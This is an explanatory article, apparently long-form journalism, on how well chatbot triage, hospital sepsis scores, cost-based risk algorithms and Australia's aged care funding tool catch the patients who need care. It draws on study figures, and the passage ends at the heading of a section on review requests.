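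ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies. All 64 involved either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The asthma patient was wheezing and had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. One explanation described his raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but also gave reasons for not treating the attack as an emergency, such as "still speaking in full sentences".

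The other five errors were all in the DKA vignette that included laboratory results. Across the single-answer set, adding measurements raised accuracy from 54.6 to 77.9 percent, mostly because the tool stopped sending people with complaints such as sore throats to a doctor. In the emergencies, adding measurements seemed to reduce accuracy, with 18 errors when the vignette included them and 15 when it did not, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

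Later that month the team ran four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. If the original set had included those cases, the reported share of emergencies underrated would have been 17 percent rather than 52. Neither number measures how often the tool misses emergencies in general, because nobody chose the cases to match the emergencies people type into it. The test does show a particular weakness with illnesses that are dangerous because of how they are likely to progress.

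The widely reported odds ratio of 11.7 also needs careful reading. It comes from the half of the vignettes with two acceptable answers. In these, the recommendation moved away from its usual level in 32 of 240 responses when a friend's or relative's comment was included, and in 8 of 240 when it wasn't, a fourfold difference. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes, and its confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6. The abstract describes friends and family playing symptoms down, but some of the comments were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 shifts went towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted. A friend's reassurance can therefore change the recommendation in a borderline case, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found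 no significant effect in clear ones.

The study found no significant effect of race either. The tool under-triaged 17.0 percent of Black patients and 14.3 percent of white patients, but the data are too sparse to rule out a difference of 14 percentage points against Black patients or 8 points against white patients.

Apart from its urgency ratings, ChatGPT Health can display a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms and in none when it added normal blood tests. The researchers then wrote five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts. Across all 14 vignettes, the banner appeared for only four, and it appeared more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one. The replies to the 27-year-old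 still advised seeing a doctor within a day or two, but a user who has never seen the banner cannot know that it is missing.

### The objections

Several of the referees' comments, which the journal published in the *Peer Review File*, anticipated the later dispute. One referee doubted that vignettes written by clinicians resemble what consumers type, and pointed out that people in a true emergency are more likely to call 911 than to consult a chatbot. Another objected that the prompt forced the tool to choose one of four letters, when it might hedge if allowed to answer freely. The same referee pointed out that the main claim rested on only four vignettes, and added that the researchers had not really tested the tool 960 times, because the 16 variations mostly made no difference to the answers.

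Ramaswamy and colleagues, who had no data on real use, accepted that their study had limited realism and began calling it a stress test. They defended the focus on emergencies by saying that ChatGPT Health is available at all hours and does not turn away urgent questions. They also argued that real users, who leave things out, would probably get worse advice than the tidy vignettes produced.

OpenAI rejected that inference. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". In a statement to Medical Economics, the company said that it had designed the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access so far. The number of users affects the scale of any harm. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*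 (2026) puts ChatGPT Health's daily users at about 40 million, but that appears to be OpenAI's count of people who ask ChatGPT about health in any form.

### Retests on other models

The most direct check on the Mount Sinai result did not involve ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where the researchers work. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 vignettes, without the added comments and obstacles, to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied two things, the wording of the case and the form of the answer. Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes came out as follows:

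| | Model must pick a level | Model answers in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai's wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | 21% | 50% |

With the original prompt, every error was on the asthma case without measurements. The jump to 50 percent comes mostly from how the answers were scored. All the under-rated prose answers were only one level too low. For DKA without laboratory results, the models typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient had no way to check. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the prose answers. They were told to score only the main recommendation, and they classified this advice as "within 24–48 hours".

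A doctor on the team thought two of these replies gave safe advice and an appropriate triage level, and disagreed that the asthma case had to be an emergency. One doctor's opinion against three who had worked from guidelines doesn't settle what the man with the inhaler should have done, but it does show that part of the 52 percent reflects disagreement among doctors.

I think the table in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' paper supports their conclusion that these models have no single under-triage rate.

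But conditional advice also relies on the patient to check the condition. The patient has to own a ketone meter, use it properly and act on the reading, and the chatbot receives no signal if they do none of this. About 60 percent of all prose answers made going to hospital depend on information the model did not have.

Only 37 percent of the answers asked the patient a direct question, which is relevant to OpenAI's defence because a conversation helps only if the chatbot asks the right thing before it advises. Hua and colleagues tested this by rebuilding 500 cases from medical dialogues and similar sources and releasing the patient's information in up to three stages. When the right response was to ask for more information, eleven models given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented did so only 33.5 percent of the time, and they often recommended care too soon. The exact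 figure deserves some caution because GPT-5.5 both drafted the cases and classified the answers, though a doctoral student and a medical trainee checked the difficult cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider the most important missing experiment to be a test with scripted patient replies, in which the model may ask questions before it decides.

Newer models may be better, at least on some illnesses. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, covers questions about breathing problems. It reports under-triage in 8 percent of ChatGPT-5.5's responses to high-risk scenarios, 16 percent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 22 percent of Grok 4.1's, based on 50 responses per model. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash differ by four errors, so the ranking is less certain than the percentages suggest.

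The models are about as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, so a clinic can't rely on their stated confidence to decide which cases to send to a clinician. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6 percent of 1,665 confidence ratings were "high", including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots underrated. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79 percent when it was right and 76 percent when it was wrong, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the vignettes.

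### When members of the public do the typing

In all of these tests, researchers wrote the messages. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) instead gave medical scenarios to ordinary adults and asked them to decide what care to seek. They randomly assigned each participant either to consult an LLM or to use whatever other sources they normally would.

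Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, explains that the LLMs gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice on their own, but their accuracy fell steeply when participants supplied the information. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, reports that participants who had talked to a chatbot named the right condition only about a third of the time, and 43 percent chose the right next step. The other 57 percent includes participants who chose to go to hospital needlessly, so it is not a rate of under-triage.

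Two participants were given the same scenario, in which the condition was life-threatening. One typed that it was "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told them to go straight to the emergency room. The other described the headache without that phrase, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying at home. Bean told Riddle that people do not know what they are supposed to tell the model, whereas doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient would not think to mention. The pregnant woman who told NHS 111 that she was leaking urine had the same problem with a human call handler, who was following a script.

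Ranji also blames the participants' misreading of the replies and the models' tendency to focus on a single term. OpenAI responded that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since corrected some of the problems. Even if so, a better model does not by itself fix a message that leaves out the important symptom. The trial was also limited because its participants were not ill. Someone who really had that kind of headache might well describe it adequately, or might be too confused to type.

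Doctors disagree about what to advise patients in the meantime. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that he encourages patients to use these tools, because the advice is much better than nothing and care is hard to get. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School sees value in using them before or after an appointment, but discourages people from using them to triage emergencies.

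### Software that advises the triage nurse

Hospital triage tools have an advantage because a nurse has already measured the patient's pulse and blood pressure. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital triage. Four of them, all from adult emergency departments, were similar enough to combine. These four measured how well a model predicted which patients would need critical care or deteriorate.

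The combined result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.874. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Conventional triage scored between 0.74 and 0.80 in the same studies. The results varied widely between hospitals, and Ashour and colleagues expect a model in a new setting to score between 0.80 and 0.92.

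An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients. It doesn't measure how many emergencies the model misses, which depends on where the hospital sets the threshold. To estimate that number, Ashour and colleagues modelled 10,000 emergency visits and projected that AI-assisted triage would lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses but also 45 to 120 more false escalations.

If 5 percent of the 10,000 patients are critically ill, the software would catch 10 to 40 more of those 500 and raise extra false alarms for about 1 percent of the other 9,500. If the low estimate of extra catches goes with the low estimate of extra false alarms, and the high with the high, that is three or four false escalations for each additional critical patient found. Most emergency doctors would probably accept this, though in a crowded department each false escalation pushes another patient back in the queue.

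Ashour and colleagues calculated these gains, which nobody has observed, from reported accuracy and assumed rates of illness. They describe the results as illustrative. Of the 14 prediction-model studies they assessed, they rated only one at low risk of bias. The four studies behind the combined AUC date from 2018 to 2021.

The projections also leave out the nurse, who may ignore a correct warning or accept a false reassurance. The review cites a multisite study by Hinson and colleagues as evidence from departments that used AI advice. The study compared results before and after the departments introduced the software, with no control group, so other changes in the same period could explain any improvement. The only randomised trial in the review concerned remote triage rather than AI. It is therefore still unclear whether fewer patients come to harm when a nurse sees a score.

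*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared the urgency levels assigned to about 1,500 children and found that nurses agreed with physicians in 53.1 percent of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76.1 percent and Grok 3 in 47.0 percent. These figures measure agreement with a physician, not what later happened to the child, but they are a reason not to compare software with a nurse who never errs. The two models also differed widely, so much depends on which one a hospital buys.

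### From vignettes to lost patients

Researchers who use vignettes instead of real clinic cases know the right answer in advance for every case, including those the software rates as harmless, so they can calculate sensitivity without tracing patients. They can also change one detail and keep the rest. This is how the Mount Sinai team discovered that normal blood tests could make the crisis banner disappear, an effect that real records would have been unlikely to reveal.

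Multiplying 52 percent by the number of people who use a chatbot would not give a count of lost patients. That count also depends on how many users have an emergency, how many follow the advice, and how many go to hospital anyway when their breathing gets worse, and vignettes don't measure any of these.

Few studies have looked at real users, and they mostly concern older software. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review from October 2026, found only four, all of tools that follow fixed rules. Three compared the tool's advice with the judgement of a nurse or doctor. A Dutch study of a smartphone app recruited 4,456 people but could assess safety for only 126. The fourth, of an American Covid-19 tool, looked at the care people used over the next 48 hours, which comes closest to checking whether anyone was lost.

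Rule-based tools may well be more cautious. Ashour and colleagues report that symptom checkers caught more than 90 percent of urgent cases in the studies that measured this, and that they sent many people to care they did not need.

Some of the data needed for a better answer exist. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 completed Symptomate sessions from 2025, including the urgency level for each session and what users said they intended to do next. But the site is not attached to any health system and the logs are anonymous, so no one can tell from them which users advised to stay at home ended up in hospital.

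## What happens to patients whom a risk score does not flag?

Unlike symptom websites, hospitals usually have records of what happened to their patients, so researchers can count the patients a risk score should have flagged but didn't. They have done this in particular detail for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is easy to miss because, as CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* points out, signs such as fever and a fast heart rate are common in other conditions.

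The most closely studied score is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of EHRs. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

### From a patient's record to an alert

A risk score uses data already in the electronic health record (EHR), such as age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines. Epic's first model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results into a total, z, and converts z into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Epic's software reported the result on a scale from 0 to 100 and recalculated it about every 15 minutes.

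The hospital then chooses a threshold. A committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, so a score of 6 triggered an alert and a score of 5 did not, although patients with those scores probably had almost the same risk. The score is also not a percentage. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 on Epic's newer model does not mean a 60 percent risk of sepsis.

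### What a missing alert was worth

In 2021, Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7 percent. The model produced alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, which gives a sensitivity of 33 percent. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly left unflagged, works out at 83 percent. At those rates, 1,000 admissions would divide up like this:

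| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Of the 819 patients whom the score did not flag, 772 (94 percent) did not have sepsis. But 93 percent of all the patients were free of sepsis, so seeing no alert should have lowered a nurse's estimate of the chance of sepsis only from 7 percent to just under 6.

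Staff could easily come to trust sepsis alert software too much. On an ordinary shift, nearly every unflagged patient turns out not to have sepsis, which looks like proof that the software works. *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* lists time pressure and heavy workloads among the barriers to managing sepsis, and a nurse with too many patients will naturally start with the one who has an alert. When someone fails to act because a machine gave no prompt, psychologists call it an omission error. These errors are hard to measure on a ward because nobody records the checks a nurse decided not to make.

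Doctors and nurses were also looking for sepsis, so some of the 47 unflagged patients were treated anyway, as were some of the 23 whom the model flagged. In the Michigan study, only 183 of the flagged sepsis patients (about 5 per 1,000 admissions) had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

### A score that followed the doctors

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traces the gap to how Epic defined sepsis in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model was therefore trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time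 they recognised it, although, as Singh said, "we know that clinicians miss sepsis."

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They took 77,582 hospital stays and calculated the model's accuracy three times, using fewer of its scores each time:

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
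|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included antibiotics, intravenous fluids, and the blood cultures and lactate tests that clinicians use to look for sepsis. Before any of these signs appeared, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Part of the drop in performance may come from having less data early in a stay. But the model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the patient's score. Patients whom no one suspected of having sepsis were therefore less likely to be flagged, though they needed an alert most.

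Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company said that its system had helped save thousands of lives and that Michigan's low threshold would produce more false positives. But Epic itself suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds that Michigan's missed. TechTarget describes a study of five other hospitals in which thresholds of 8 to 10 gave fewer false alarms but missed a larger share of true cases. At those settings, the model was also slower than two older checklists.

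The Epic sepsis model had similar results outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and reports an AUC of 0.65. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

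### Epic's second version

In 2022, Epic released a new model that replaced the logistic regression with a large set of decision trees, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company also replaced its old definition of sepsis with the international consensus definition.

The updated sepsis model performs better than the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The updated model's accuracy fell only slightly when they counted just the scores from before clinicians had shown any suspicion of sepsis. But as of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations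 were still using the original model.

To compare hospitals, Wong and colleagues set each hospital's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases and missed 40 percent. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases without any warning that something was wrong.

The 60 percent also excludes some patients. At Michigan, 30 percent of patients with sepsis met the criteria in their first hour at the hospital, before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded them because Epic considers scores unreliable at that stage. If such patients counted as missed, sensitivity would be 42 percent at Michigan and between 48 and 54 percent at the other three systems. Doctors may well have recognised many of these patients on arrival, but without a reliable score.

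The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff eventually took a culture and gave antibiotics, so anyone whom both the software and the staff missed would appear in the data as a patient without sepsis whom the model had correctly not flagged. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which affects any study that uses treatment to decide who was ill.

### Lower thresholds and tired staff

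A hospital that wants to miss fewer patients can lower the threshold. Dutta and colleagues ran the new model silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, where 2.9 percent of visits involved sepsis. Their results imply the following for every 1,000 visits:

| Setting | Sepsis flagged | Sepsis missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 17 | 12 | 70 |
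| Threshold of 9 | 24 | 5 | 188 |

The lower threshold catches seven more patients with sepsis but adds 118 false alarms, about 17 for each additional patient. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more patients, and the alerts remain unreliable. Even at scores that hardly anyone reached, fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Seventeen extra assessments may be worth doing to find one case of sepsis, if staff carry them out. Alert fatigue is when staff stop responding to alerts because so many are false. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that Epic's original model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. When that happens, the sensitivity in the table no longer describes the care patients get, because patients whose alerts are ignored get no more help from the model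 than patients it never flags.

The usual count of false alerts may also be too low. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays at three Massachusetts hospitals. When they judged each patient once, by the highest score, there were about 6 false alerts for every true one. But staff see scores as they change and don't know which will be the highest. When the researchers checked every hour whether a high score preceded sepsis within the next eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one.

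Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, but note that it cannot make the alerts more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting can also hide correct alerts. Patients who develop sepsis have often set off a false alert earlier in their stay, and if a nurse dismisses it, a later, correct alert may be muted. When alerts were muted for eight hours, the hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The hospitals in this study used the general version of the model, so one trained on their own patients might do better.

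### Predicting cost instead of need

A score can predict its target accurately and still miss people who need care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that US health systems used to select patients for programmes offering extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care over the following year. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and doctors were asked to consider others with fairly high scores.

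The software used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, since sick people generally use more care. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. The software therefore gave them lower scores, even though race was not an input. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that selecting patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

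A hospital that compared predicted and actual costs would have found nothing wrong, because the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Patients were also unlikely to complain, because few would have known that the programme existed or that they had narrowly missed selection for it. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar flaw, because it was also trained on the care that people had received.

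The software's developer and the researchers worked on a correction by training the model to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent. In 2024, the US health department issued a rule that bans discrimination through such tools and requires hospitals to look for any that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs. This software did not use race as an input, so a search for tools that do would have missed it.

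### Overbooking the people who struggle to attend

Clinics also use risk scores to predict which patients will miss an appointment, and then book two of those patients into the same slot. A patient whom the software expects to attend gets a slot alone. If two patients who share a slot each have a 50 percent chance of attending, on average one will come, so the doctor's time is well used. But a patient who does come has a 50 percent chance of finding the other one there, and then one of them must wait.

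Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied appointment scheduling in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than others. Software that used predictions of missed appointments to run the clinic as efficiently as possible put Black patients in overbooked slots more often, so they waited longer. The researchers warn that a bad experience may discourage patients from coming back. Another missed appointment would then raise a patient's predicted risk and make the next overbooked slot more likely.

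Ordinary scheduling software minimises a combination of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and overtime. Samorani and colleagues' correction adds to this combination the waiting time of whichever racial group waits longest. In their tests, this removed the racial gap in waiting times at almost no extra cost to the clinic. However, it requires the clinic to use patients' race when booking them, which some patients and managers may resist. A clinic could avoid the problem by using the prediction to decide whom to phone or offer transport, though that takes money and staff.

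### When a prompt response seemed to help

The best-known evidence for sepsis scores concerns the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and Bayesian Health now sells. Adams, Henry and colleagues published the main study in 2022. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

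That comparison is between quick and slow responses to an alert, not between hospitals with and without TREWS. Clinicians may have responded faster when the ward was well staffed or the sepsis was easy to recognise, and those patients might have done better anyway. The analysis also included only flagged patients. A companion study found that TREWS flagged 82 percent of 9,805 sepsis cases, a far higher share than Epic's first model flagged in Michigan, but the main result does not cover the outcomes of the nearly 1,800 people TREWS did not flag.

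More recent figures have the same weakness. MedCity News (2026) quotes a doctor at MemorialCare, a health system that uses Bayesian Health's software, who reports a 3.6-point reduction in deaths "when providers engage" with the flag. The doctor also says that staff now get significantly fewer alerts and trust them more. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the US regulator cleared the company's sepsis software on 30 April 2026 as substantially equivalent to an existing device, which does not prove that it saves lives.

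Randomised trials give firmer evidence, though mostly about how quickly patients are treated. The 2026 review describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which software flagged possible sepsis in the patient's record and notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. In a Thai trial, alerts raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent, but the median time fell by only four minutes.

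Hospitals can also send alerts directly to a response team instead of relying on a busy nurse to pass them on. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey connected Epic's Deterioration Index, a more general score, to its rapid response teams, which treat patients who suddenly get worse. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports an 18 percent reduction in mortality. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) adds that the teams were called out more often and describes the result as an association, so other changes at the hospitals may account for some of the reduction.

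*Digital innovation in healthcare* analysed the records of 718,000 patients at English hospital trusts and found that the odds of death fell by 5 to 12 percent after sepsis screening began. After adjusting for trends already under way, it found a significant reduction in only two of the three trusts that had introduced screening.

A study of whether an alert system harms the patients it misses has to count everyone on the ward. A 2024 trial by Arabi and colleagues did this for about 60,000 patients at five Saudi hospitals. They switched on a simple alert in one group of wards after another, in random order. It fired when a patient had two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and reduced alertness. Among all patients, flagged or not, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15 percent lower on wards with the alert, after adjustment. Some unflagged patients may still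 have received less attention than before, but the benefit to others outweighed any harm this caused.

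## What happens when staff cannot overrule the algorithm?

On 1 November 2025, the people who assess older Australians for home care lost the power to overrule the software that assigns funding levels. An assessor who concludes that the software has put someone on the wrong level must now accept the result, whereas a nurse who distrusts a sepsis score can still call a doctor. Most of the failures described so far stayed hidden for a time, but a qualified assessor can see this kind of error on the day it happens.

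### From an interview to a funding level

The programme, Support at Home, pays for help such as showering and dressing so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The assessor can also use any of 11 clinically validated tests covering areas such as mobility, memory and depression. Fixed rules then determine whether the applicant is ineligible for ongoing help, qualifies for a separate entry-level programme, or receives one of eight Support at Home funding levels. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the health department insists none of this is artificial intelligence.

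Internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe three layers of calculation. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well existing help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make life harder for one person than for another with similar abilities. The government's rules include the details of the first two layers but not the regression equations used in the third.

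An official called an assessment delegate then approves the funding level. The law requires the delegate to follow the criteria in the rules, and the department reads those criteria as allowing no other level. The human in the loop therefore approves every decision but has no power to refuse one.

Suppose an 84-year-old widow with dementia lives alone in Melbourne. She can wash and dress herself, but she leaves the gas on. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee from the official who oversees the aged care system, argues that the first layer of the funding calculation has too much influence on the result. The widow may count as independent because she can physically perform the tasks, which steers her towards a low funding level before the calculation includes her dementia.

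A separate points system determines how soon she gets a place:

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Needs home support urgently | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Has waited over six months and lives in a small rural town or remote area | 1 |

Five points make a case urgent, four make it high priority, two or three medium, and fewer than two standard. If the assessor records an urgent need, the widow scores four. She cannot reach five, and neither can any other non-Indigenous city resident with secure housing, however ill they are. The government made an exception in June 2026 for people with motor neurone disease, who now receive all five points on diagnosis.

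This arithmetic helps explain why, according to the submission, only 129 of the 131,366 people waiting for a place at the end of 2025 had an urgent rating, or about one in a thousand. An urgent rating should bring care within a month. Without a recorded urgent need, the widow would have two points and an estimated wait of six to seven months.

### An override for nursing homes but not for home care

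Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance promised assessors an override. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* adds that the government decided to remove it in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, well over a year before the change took effect. But the department presented the new restriction to assessors as a clarification. In a message prepared for 31 October 2025, it told them not to use the override to move someone from one level to another, for example from level 3 to level 4.

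The override function stayed in the software, and assessors can still use it to recommend residential care or short-term help such as end-of-life care. The widow's assessor can override the tool to recommend a nursing home, but not to give her one more level of help in her own house. The Inspector-General has heard of people whose funding fell so far short of their needs that they felt residential care was their only option. On her figures, residential care costs taxpayers about A$123,000 a year per person, compared with about A$30,000 for support at home, so underrating someone's needs can be expensive for the government too.

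An assessor who uses the override must give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides from the first day and to raise improper ones with the organisations that employ assessors, as part of managing their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach", but an employer whose contract depends on the department has a reason to discourage overrides.

Delegates can ask within 42 days to correct a mistake in the assessment itself, such as a wrongly typed answer. If every answer is right but the result still seems wrong, the only other option in the department's instructions is for the client or a registered supporter to request a review in writing within 28 days of receiving the decision. The person trained to spot the problem cannot act on it, so the request is left to the client, who may have dementia, or their supporter.

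### The case for fixed rules

Ministers have a serious argument for removing the override. A royal commission into aged care recommended a single assessment process, and Mark Butler, the health minister, told reporters that outcomes had previously "varied wildly", according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Minister Butler doorstop, Canberra* (2026). If two people with the same needs get different amounts of help because they had different assessors, one of them loses out, and probably no one notices. The department also argues that money for aged care is limited and that standard rules share it more fairly. An assessor who raises one client's level sees the benefit to that client but not the harm to people further back in the queue.

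The aged care minister, Sam Rae, also credits the new system with shorter waits for assessment and better accuracy, in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Minister Butler, doorstop* (2026). The figures partly support his claim about waits. *Aged care single assessment system*, by Australia's national audit office (ANAO), puts the number awaiting assessment at about 113,150 in October 2025, and the Inspector-General puts it at 98,606 at the end of March 2026. The median wait was 25 days in early 2026, down from 27 in 2024–25 but up from 14 in 2020–21.

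Accuracy is harder to establish than consistency, because a rule can treat everyone alike and still give too little to everyone with dementia. Fixed rules also leave some variation between assessors, because their interviews can produce different answers. One assessor may visit and notice burnt saucepans, while another may telephone and hear that everything is fine. Many assessors told the Inspector-General that older people tend to understate how much help they need. Assessors who cannot change the result may also be tempted to adjust the answers that produce it, which would override the algorithm without recording a reason.

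### What the trials tested

Before the change took effect, the department gave its officials a suggested answer in case they were asked how anyone could know that the algorithm would get the outcome right without clinical judgement. The answer began with the fact that the algorithm was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments.

Those assessments came from a three-month pilot that began in April 2023. The department hired a consulting firm, Taylor Fry, to review the data, and the firm's report is among the released papers. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system running alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. The firm said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. It wrote that it was "out of scope for us to examine" whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

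The firm also found that assessors had hardly used the memory tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them of their importance. One of these tests was designed for Indigenous Australians. In its prepared answers, the department ruled out an override for Indigenous applicants and advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests instead.

Liao reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction. That can be true despite the department's 22,000 pilot assessments, which tested the questions and gathered the answers the department then used to build the algorithm. To test the finished algorithm, the department would have had to assess new applicants, compare the algorithm's funding levels with those set by experienced clinicians, and check later which applicants had coped.

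Critics quoted no such comparison either. An article in Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, argues that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. Errors in separate tests can also cancel out, so the number of tests is weak evidence that the tool is inaccurate. The article makes a stronger point about the lack of studies on how well these combined assessments predict the services people later use.

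### What 989 requests for review can tell

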